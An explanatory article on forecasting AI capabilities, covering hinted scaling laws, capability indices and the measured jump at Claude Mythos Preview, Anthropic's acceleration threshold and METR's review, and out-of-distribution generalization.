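They tried three kinds of hint. Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, so that at H = 0.3 the model sees the first 30%. Masking shows the whole solution with a random share of the words, 1 − H, blanked out. The researchers remove the final answer from these solutions so that a model can't simply copy it. Logit mixing brings in a stronger model as a teacher. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting these scores into probabilities. The method adds the two models' logits at each step:

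mixed logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit

At H = 0 the weaker model writes alone, and at very high H the teacher in effect writes the answer.

The main test used Delphi, a series of models with twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. On GSM8K without hints, the models score close to zero until 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scores above 7%. Accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, and larger models mostly score higher than smaller ones.

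The researchers fit one law to all these scores together:

L(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is now the base-10 logarithm of compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A is the ceiling, B is the lower end of the curve, and F is a floor below which scores do not fall. All six constants come from the fit. To forecast a larger model's score on the original test, one enters the model's compute and sets H to 0.

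The forecast works because hints can substitute for compute under the law. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 10. Raising H by 0.2 then has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10, and raising it by 0.6 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1,000. A model at 10²⁰ FLOPs with H = 0.6 should therefore score what a model at 10²³ FLOPs will score without hints. The small model's hinted answers provide evidence about a part of the curve that it can't reach without hints.

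The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast this score to within 3 points using logit mixing and only models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the target's compute. They also tested a standard law, an S-shaped curve fitted to the unhinted scores alone. Its forecast was 13 points too low when it used every model up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, as reported in the abstract, and too high when it used only the three smallest models, as in the opening figure.

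| Predictor | Largest compute in the fit | Forecast | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | above 25.9% | negative |
| Standard law | 10²⁰ FLOPs | about 13% | 13 points |
| Standard law | 10²² FLOPs | about 14% | 12 points |
| Hinted law with logit mixing | 10²⁰ FLOPs | between 23% and 29% | at most 3 points either way |

The model, its answers and the metric are the same in every row. With a tolerance of 10 points, the result is lower than expected in the first row, a jump in the second and third, and unremarkable in the last. Raising the compute limit of the standard fit from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs brought its forecast only one point closer to the result, whereas the hints brought the forecast at least ten points closer.

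Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points. The benchmarks included AIME, a competition maths exam, and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts. For these families, the researchers averaged the forecasts from masking and truncation. On Delphi, the average did well partly because masking alone forecast too little over long extrapolations and truncation forecast too much, so their errors offset each other.

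Part of the improvement comes from how badly the standard law can fail. For Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, a standard fit to the two smallest models predicted an AIME score close to 100% for the version with 32 billion parameters. That version scored about 12%, and the hinted forecast missed by 3 points. The standard fit used ten attempts at each of 60 problems. In a separate experiment with 4,096 attempts per problem, the two small models scored 0.175% and 0.665%, so in 600 attempts one would expect about one right answer from the first and four from the second. With so few successes, one more or one fewer changes the fit drastically. Fitting the same kind of curve to the more precise scores gives a forecast of roughly 20%. Most of the 88-point miss therefore came from imprecise measurement. Hu and colleagues' approach could also have reduced that imprecision, but it would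 have taken some 246,000 attempts per model. The hinted forecast needed about 13,000.

### What the hints add

The hinted law uses much more information than the standard one. Truncation and masking require a correct worked solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with solutions, but for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam the researchers generated them with far stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They used only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, in part because they needed a correct solution for each. For Delphi, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was given the full solution. Nobody can build these hints for a problem that neither people nor existing models can solve.

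Making a test easier is not enough by itself. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced a model's answer with the correct one with probability H. If the model's unhinted score is s, its hinted score is

H + (1 − H)·s

All models with s = 0 then have the same scores at every hint level, no matter how close each is to solving the problems. The researchers prove more generally that whenever the hinted score is a fixed function of the unhinted score, the hinted scores can't improve on the best forecast from the unhinted ones. To be useful, a hint has to reveal differences between models with the same score on the original test.

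A smooth substitute for accuracy did not solve the problem either. The researchers measured how well each Delphi model predicts the text of the worked solutions, which improves steadily with compute, and then tried to convert this measure into accuracy. When they used only the small models, the conversion was based on the same near-zero scores, and the forecast for the largest model was close to zero, which was 16 to 24 points too low. Adding stronger models from elsewhere improved the conversion, but small errors in the smooth measure still produced large errors in predicted accuracy.

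Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used worked solutions to predict model accuracy with measures other than average loss. For instance, they recorded how often the next token in an expert's solution was among a model's top choices, with extra weight on rare tokens or on points where the model was uncertain. Forecasts of accuracy later in a training run, up to 18 times the compute ahead, had roughly half the error when they used such measures instead of loss or compute.

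All the forecasts in *Hinted Scaling Laws* are retrospective, since the large models already existed. The researchers also chose the form of their law after seeing scores from complete model families, including the models they later held out. These forecasts are therefore weaker evidence than ones published before training, although the researchers tested the standard law on the same held-out models.

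### Where the fits still fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores follow the usual law, a linear relationship with the transformed loss. They found a close fit on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores either fell with scale, rose and then fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or climbed suddenly.

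Small changes in method could alter the pattern. Researchers who compare models trained on different texts have to measure their loss on some common text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the order reversed when they measured it on programming code. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses.

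The 39% figure depends on the predictor. A task whose scores follow an S-shaped curve counts as a failure of the straight-line law, even if the right S-shaped curve could have forecast them. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, dropped the assumption of a fixed curve and trained a neural network on the records of 144 training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network forecast scores on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99 points. An S-shaped law that predicts scores from the loss had a mean error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The gain varied by task. On BoolQ, the network's error was 5.3 points and the law's was 6.5, while always guessing the average score would have given an error of 7.0.

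The small models used to fit a scaling law may also be badly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each model size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not reliably fit a scaling law for the loss of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. A forecaster who tunes too little could therefore mistake poor training of the small models for a break in the trend. Even with good tuning, small errors compound when extrapolating the loss, and forecasting task scores requires a further step.

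Random seeds limit forecasts in a different way. Zhao and colleagues, who found that scores can split into two clusters at a given model size, also plotted a separate curve across sizes for each seed. On a counting task, one seed gave a nearly straight line and another gave a sudden jump, with the same data and settings. The split in the Qwen2.5-0.5B runs also depended on the training mixture. With 5% MMLU questions instead of 10%, most of the 80 runs scored near zero, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better.

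Predicting from loss instead of compute may not help here. The training losses of the 80 runs had a distribution with a single smooth peak, while their losses on MMLU formed clusters, so training loss seems to be of little use for predicting which cluster a run will fall into. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

Seeds mattered for the hinted forecasts too. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra Delphi models so that every budget below 10²³ FLOPs had three seeds, and averaged their scores. With logit mixing, the mean error over nine choices of training set was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 using only the original seed at each budget. Averaging makes the small models' scores more reliable, but the target score of 25.9% at 10²³ FLOPs still comes from a single run. Another seed might have scored differently, and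 the study can't show by how much.

A predictor can also go out of date when developers find better ways to train models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after further training, such as fine-tuning. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of such models stay below, as an S-shaped function of pretraining compute. They divided the models into four periods from 2022 to March 2025, fitted the boundary to models from one period, and checked it on models from the next.

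On four benchmarks, covering science questions, broad knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The share can't exceed 100%, so it could only have missed that range by falling below 96%. A second error measure, which also penalizes boundaries that are too high, was stable on these benchmarks as well. The boundary was modestly more accurate than a much simpler one that ignored compute, with an average error in the share of 2.2 points against 3.6 across all six benchmarks. The tests covered only the range of compute already seen, so the result concerns stability over time and not extrapolation to larger models.

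The boundary fitted to earlier models was too low for later ones on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. More than the intended 2% of models released between July and September 2024 scored above it. A forecaster who relied on this boundary would have counted too many of these models as exceptional for their compute, when the score attainable with that compute had risen.

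## Capability jumps measured against a trend line

Zhang and colleagues compared models that had used similar amounts of pretraining compute. Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into a new commercial model, so public claims about capability jumps usually use a different predictor, a line fitted to earlier models' scores by release date. A single benchmark is only useful for this briefly, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. So forecasters first combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one number.

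### How to compute a jump

A common method for building an index is item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had taken different tests. In its two-parameter form, used in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the chance that model i gets question j right is

P = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the hinted law, θᵢ is the model's ability, and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. The constant aⱼ measures how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group, applies the same theory to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Any subset of the benchmarks gives an estimate of a model's ability, though a less certain one than the full set.

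The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

To measure a jump, a forecaster fits a line to the scores of frontier models, those that scored higher than every model before them, with a slope in points per year. A new model's gap is its score minus the line's value on its release date. The gap divided by the slope is the model's lead, the extra time the old trend would have needed to reach that score. Alternatively, the forecaster can choose a breakpoint, fit separate lines before and after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

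A lead and a slope ratio can give very different impressions of the same result. Suppose the late line starts on the old trend at the breakpoint and reaches the new model's score T months later. Then

slope ratio = 1 + lead / T

A lead of five months gives a ratio of 3.5 if the breakpoint was two months ago, 2.1 if it was four and a half months ago, and 1.4 if it was a year ago.

The gap in points, the lead and the slope ratio all depend on the shape of the scale, but only the gap depends on its unit. The S-shaped formula determines the index's scale, so models that now lie on a straight line could lie on a curve under a different formula.

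### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The *System Card* (2026), the capability and safety report published with the model, introduced Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called the AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

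Anthropic fitted two-piece lines to its own frontier models, placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The late slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the early slope. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The early slopes were almost equal, so nearly all of the difference between the two ratios comes from the length of the late window. In the two-month window, an error of two points in Mythos Preview's score would change the late slope by about 12 points a year and the ratio by about 0.8.

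Errors of that size are plausible because most of the benchmarks in the AECI are too easy for Mythos Preview. If a is 0.1, two models with abilities of 155 and 161 score 43% and 57% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 158. On one with a difficulty of 130, they score 92% and 96%, and a few badly worded questions could hide the difference. The shortage of hard tests has continued. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

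Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It describes Mythos Preview's error bars as "quite large", but they may still be too narrow because the subsets overlap heavily. For a simple average, results from such subsets vary only about half as much as results from new sets of benchmarks of the same kind. Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Wide intervals are normal for these indices. For example, Epoch AI's public index lists GPT-4 at 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

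A model's first score depends on the benchmarks that exist when it comes out, and harder ones appear later. Every new frontier model may therefore look like a break in the trend at first and settle onto the line afterwards. Anthropic tested this with a walk-forward analysis, refitting the whole index at each past release date using only the data available at the time. The card describes the check but gives no figures from it. Anthropic does report that the size of the bend varied significantly with the dataset and method.

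Anthropic measured the gap nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. It fitted a straight line to eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line, a lead of about five months (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

The early slope dropped from 15.7 to 13.6 between the two cards, although both lines ended at Opus 4.6. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an analysis in a statistical newsletter, gives a likely reason. In the first card, Anthropic mistakenly assigned the score of 130 to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. If the upper end of the scale stayed the same, assigning 130 to a stronger model would have stretched the scale and made every slope steeper. Correcting such a mistake changes the number of points per year but not the lead or the slope ratio.

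### A jump in one field

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index for cybersecurity. Most of them test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). With a tolerance of five months, the central estimates make Mythos Preview a jump and GPT-5.5 an ordinary release, but Mythos Preview's interval includes values above and below the tolerance.

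Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traces part of this disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version partners received in April was much stronger. Many benchmarks in the first comparisons were also nearly saturated, and the difference became clear only with newer ones.

A benchmark can reach its ceiling well below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can attack 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the required kind of attack. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. Otherwise, a model that had solved every solvable task would have appeared to have about a third of the test left. In this case, any ceiling from 50% upwards gave similar results.

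### What later models did to the jump

A single model above the trend line may reflect a one-time jump, after which progress continues at the old rate, or an increase in the rate itself. Distinguishing the two requires results from later models, which would stay above the line by the same amount in the first case and by a growing amount in the second.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only about 1 point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead of it. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic rescored three models on a reduced set of 11 benchmarks. The Claude Opus 5 system card gives scores for that model and for Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026.

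| Model | AECI score | 95% interval | Benchmarks | Position relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | not given | 11 | about 1 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | not given | 11 | on trend |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | not given | 11 | about 5.8 points above |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 | above |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 | above |

The scores in the table come from different refits of the index. Anthropic reruns the whole fit whenever it adds models, so old scores shift slightly, by amounts that it says are well within the error bars. The lead of Mythos 5 can still be estimated roughly. If Opus 4.7 was 1 point above the line at 154.1, the line was at about 153 in mid-April and, rising 13.6 points a year, at about 155 in early June. Mythos 5 was then about 6 points above the line, about the same as Mythos Preview two months earlier. This looks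 more like a one-time jump than a faster trend. However, a doubled rate would have produced a gap of only about 8 points by then, which is within the interval of about 2 to 10 points for Mythos 5.

Opus 5 was the first model in Anthropic's Opus class to score above the old trend. Anthropic calls the picture inconclusive and does not interpret the score as another bend after the one at Mythos Preview.

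None of the three Opus models changed the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates it from frontier models only. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview, so this rule excluded the two results closest to the old line. Opus 5 has the highest score in the table, but Anthropic also left it out of the ratio and describes it as statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. A forecaster who fitted a line to every major release would have found a smaller bend in April.

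### What other curves did to the jump

The straight line is one choice of predictor. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to data up to a cutoff and measured how well the curve predicted the next six months. It then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the test.

Epoch AI's comparison covered four measures of capability, including the ECI, an index of maths benchmarks, and the logarithm of the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. On these three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models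 started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast.

On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts at these problems and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change in pace. It warns that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and maths, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore train models directly on similar problems.

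Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A forecaster who expects reasoning models to improve at a faster rate will find a smaller gap at each new release than one who extends a single line from 2023. The choice of trend line may have a modest effect on Mythos Preview's jump, since Anthropic describes the earlier trend in its own models as steady.

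A later jump looks larger when measured against a sigmoid, a curve that eventually levels off, than against an exponential. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the early part of a sigmoid looks almost the same. When the exponential is at a fraction x of the sigmoid's ceiling, the matching sigmoid is at x/(1 + x) of it. When the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the sigmoid is only 9% lower, a difference that noise in the data could easily hide. When the exponential reaches the ceiling, the sigmoid is at half of it. A forecaster who had fitted the exponential would then find a model on that curve unremarkable, while one who had fitted the sigmoid would find its time horizon twice as long as expected.

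### Why the line bent

The size of a jump is weak evidence of its cause. After the release of Mythos Preview, for example, Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 large organizations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and spending much more on the search for flaws could have produced a spike even with older models. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

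The cause of the AECI bend matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. The first is an absolute level of capability at which its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, such as a doubling, caused by automating the research.

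Anthropic uses the slope of the trend line as a first check, reasoning that if progress has not accelerated, AI has probably not accelerated it. This holds only if everything else that drives progress keeps its old pace. If growth in computing power had slowed, for instance, AI could have sped up research without making the slope steeper.

The slope did change with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI. The most direct was that the gains it could identify came from human research, and the people involved confirmed in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the research is confidential.

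Another reason concerned productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though their answers varied widely. Anthropic argues that this does not make progress four times as fast, since researchers still need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimates that progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling its speed would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If the speed of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent would be about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress by about 30%.

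Anthropic also followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified.

The remaining argument was that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so it can't show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. That is correct, but it is not evidence against AI having caused the bend. If earlier models had doubled the pace of research, the policy's second condition would have been met before Mythos Preview existed.

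Another possible explanation is training compute. Mythos Preview belongs to a new and apparently larger class of model than Opus, and outsiders have guessed that its training took about 10²⁷ FLOPs. If Anthropic used an unusually large amount of compute, a trend line based on release dates would underpredict the model's capabilities, while one based on compute might not. The lead over the date-based trend would then shrink once compute returned to its usual growth. (Progress that compute does not explain is usually called algorithmic progress, which is also a residual.) Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fit this explanation, since both were close to the old trend. Opus 5 fits it less well unless it also used an unusually large amount of compute. There are no reliable public compute figures for any of these models, and 10²⁷ FLOPs would be close to the longer industry-wide trend.

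### METR's assessment

METR staff examined the question from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely.

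According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9.

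The ratio also depended on whose models METR included, and was 1.4 with models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

An industry's growth can even accelerate when no company in it has changed its pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, the growth of the leading companies' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in 2026. Someone who tracked only the total would have reported an acceleration that separate trend lines for each company would have predicted.

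METR had scores from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these scores are evidence of a steeper slope rather than a single step. The public models alone could be explained by one step at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. He writes that this explanation fails when the internal models are included, and the estimated ratio rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Including these models changes the information set behind the estimate, and the public cannot inspect them.

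METR is less certain about the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's share. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, or 0.72, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The overall pace could be read as just missing or meeting a threshold of 2, but the pace due to AI alone misses it more clearly.

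### Thresholds stated as a ratio

In general form, a safety threshold based on the pace of progress is

rₙ / r₀ ≥ k

where rₙ is the current rate of progress, r₀ is the rate in a baseline period, and k is the multiple that triggers action. Anthropic's example of a doubling sets k at 2, and a stricter definition of dramatic acceleration might set it at 5. The baseline rate plays the part of the predictor, and k that of the tolerance.

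Anthropic came close to its own threshold in 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2, since the interval around the AECI ratio alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

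This kind of threshold also needs a stated time window. By the slope-ratio formula, a single step that puts a model five months ahead of the trend meets a threshold of k = 2 for five months after the breakpoint, and k = 5 for about five weeks. Over a full year, the ratio is only 1.4. In its later system cards, Anthropic accordingly asks whether a doubling is "sustained".

Re-estimating the baseline slope r₀ can move a result across the threshold even if the models stay the same. The steepest late slope in the Mythos Preview card was 67.4 points a year, which is 4.3 times the early slope of 15.7. The Opus 4.7 card revised the early slope to 13.6, which would raise the ratio to just under 5. If the revision came from a change of scale, that higher ratio is wrong, because the late slope would have needed the same correction. Someone could easily make this mistake by using a baseline copied from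 an old document.

In other cases both baselines are legitimate. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. A developer now progressing five times as fast as the older, non-reasoning models meets a threshold of k = 5 against that baseline, but its ratio is between 1.7 and 2.5 against the rate of the reasoning models.

The choice matters most if the developer updates the baseline regularly. Suppose the rate of progress doubles every year. The ratio to a fixed baseline passes 5 after about two years and four months. If r₀ is always the previous year's rate, the ratio is 2 every year and never reaches 5, even when progress has become a thousand times as fast as at the start.

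## Out-of-distribution generalization and the baseline behind it

A trend line predicts a new model's score from its release date. In research on generalization, researchers usually predict it from another of the model's scores, its accuracy on test data from the same source as its training data. Such test data are in distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out of distribution (OOD). A model generalizes well if it does better on OOD data than its ID accuracy would suggest. That judgment therefore depends on both the training set, which determines which data are OOD, and the baseline, which determines the score the model has to beat.

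### What can differ between training and test

The term "out of distribution" (OOD) is defined by negation. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls a problem in-distribution if the process that generated the training examples is indistinguishable from the one that generated the test examples, and OOD otherwise. For a translation system trained on UN documents, translating new UN documents is an in-distribution problem, while translating love letters, tax forms or UN documents from 1950 is an OOD problem.

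In a data source, p(x) is how often each input x occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each label y is for a given input. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses "distribution shift" to mean that p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, as when a dog is photographed in fog but is still labelled a dog. The paper distinguishes this from inputs that belong to none of the training classes, such as a horse shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. p(y|x) can also change while p(x) stays the same, as when a service recommends products to users whose preferences vary over time.

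The classifier should give the same answer in fog as in sunshine and decline to label the horse, while the recommender should change its answers. Success in one of these cases is therefore little evidence of success in the others.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize the standard definition of OOD data as data from a different distribution. Taken literally, it covers almost every real test set, since two collections of data rarely match exactly. They replace it with four types of distribution: transformed, related, complement and synthetic. They also provide a template for stating which shifts a study covers. They worry that people will mistake progress on one type for progress on OOD data in general.

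A model's uncertainty and internal features are poor indicators of whether an input is OOD, though many detection methods rely on them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on ID classes can't be expected to recognize OOD inputs. A classifier trained on cats and dogs, for example, may be confident about a picture that shows neither, and unsure about a badly lit cat from its own training source.

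### Training sets the size of the web

For years, most OOD tests of image models were designed for models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. One such test, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise, artificial weather and compression errors to ImageNet pictures. These corruptions were new to models that had seen only clean pictures. Many later models trained on LAION, a set of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of these corruptions and easily found similar pictures. Most of the corruptions were no longer OOD for the new models, even though the test images had not changed.

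They built a replacement from six artificial distortions, such as cutting a picture into bent vertical strips or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. To show that it was further from LAION than ImageNet-C was, they compared image features computed by a separate network, using a standard measure of distance between collections of images. The distance from LAION was about 70 for their test and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

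The *LAION-C* paper also uses difficulty as evidence, on the grounds that a test is probably more OOD if the same models do worse on it. This makes the label depend on the models' ability. The best models already match or beat the best of 19 human observers on *LAION-C*. If later models trained on the same data solve it, the difficulty rule would make the test less OOD, although neither the pictures nor the training data had changed. The paper acknowledges that a near-perfect score can mean either that a model generalizes very well or that the test was not strictly OOD.

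Sometimes the presumed training set is wrong in the other direction, and a standard ID test is almost entirely OOD for the model. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed small, unattractive and indecent pictures from its training data. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) calculated that only 3.4% of the pictures in ImageNet's test set, the standard ID test, would have passed these filters, mainly because the rest are too small.

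When a model's training data is undisclosed, outsiders can't make even this calculation. They can tell that a test differs from ImageNet or Wikipedia, but not whether it differs from the data the model was trained on.

### How much close matches explain

Overlap between a test set and the training data does not by itself show that the overlap explains a model's score. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this on CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* CLIP learns from images paired with captions and can then classify pictures without further training. It does unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. The researchers found near duplicates of 3.1% of these drawings in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on drawings with no similar counterpart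 in LAION and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

They then removed the advantage and retrained the model. For each test picture t, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture and deleted every LAION picture x that was more similar still:

delete x if s(t, x) > max s(t, z), over all z in ImageNet

Here, s is the similarity of two pictures as measured by a CLIP network. After this pruning, the test set was as far from LAION as from ImageNet. The retrained CLIP did worse on some tests, but its overall accuracy stayed high, so close matches in the training data can't be the main explanation. However, the pruning may have left in drawings of things outside ImageNet's classes, and the model could have learned from those what drawings look like.

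In materials science, overlap seems to explain much more. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested models on over 700 tasks that involve predicting properties of materials from a group missing from the training data, such as all compounds containing a particular element. They mostly studied formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, and measured performance with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

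Most of the tasks were easy. On one database, a neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and a much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%. The researchers therefore distinguished two senses of OOD. A test set is statistically OOD if some attribute has a different distribution from the training set, which was true of every task. The second sense depends on a model that turns each material into a list of numbers. A test set is representationally OOD if its materials' lists lie outside the region that the training data cover. The researchers projected these lists onto a plane and counted a material as outside if the density of training data around it fell below a cutoff.

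When they left out magnesium, 76% of its compounds still lay inside the covered region, but when they left out oxygen, 87% of its compounds lay outside, and R² for those was close to zero. They also examined materials with five or more elements. In 2023, Merchant and colleagues had described success on these materials after training on simpler ones as an emergent ability. By the density measure, 92% of these materials lay inside the region. The error on them was lower than on the ordinary in-distribution test and fell steadily with more training data.

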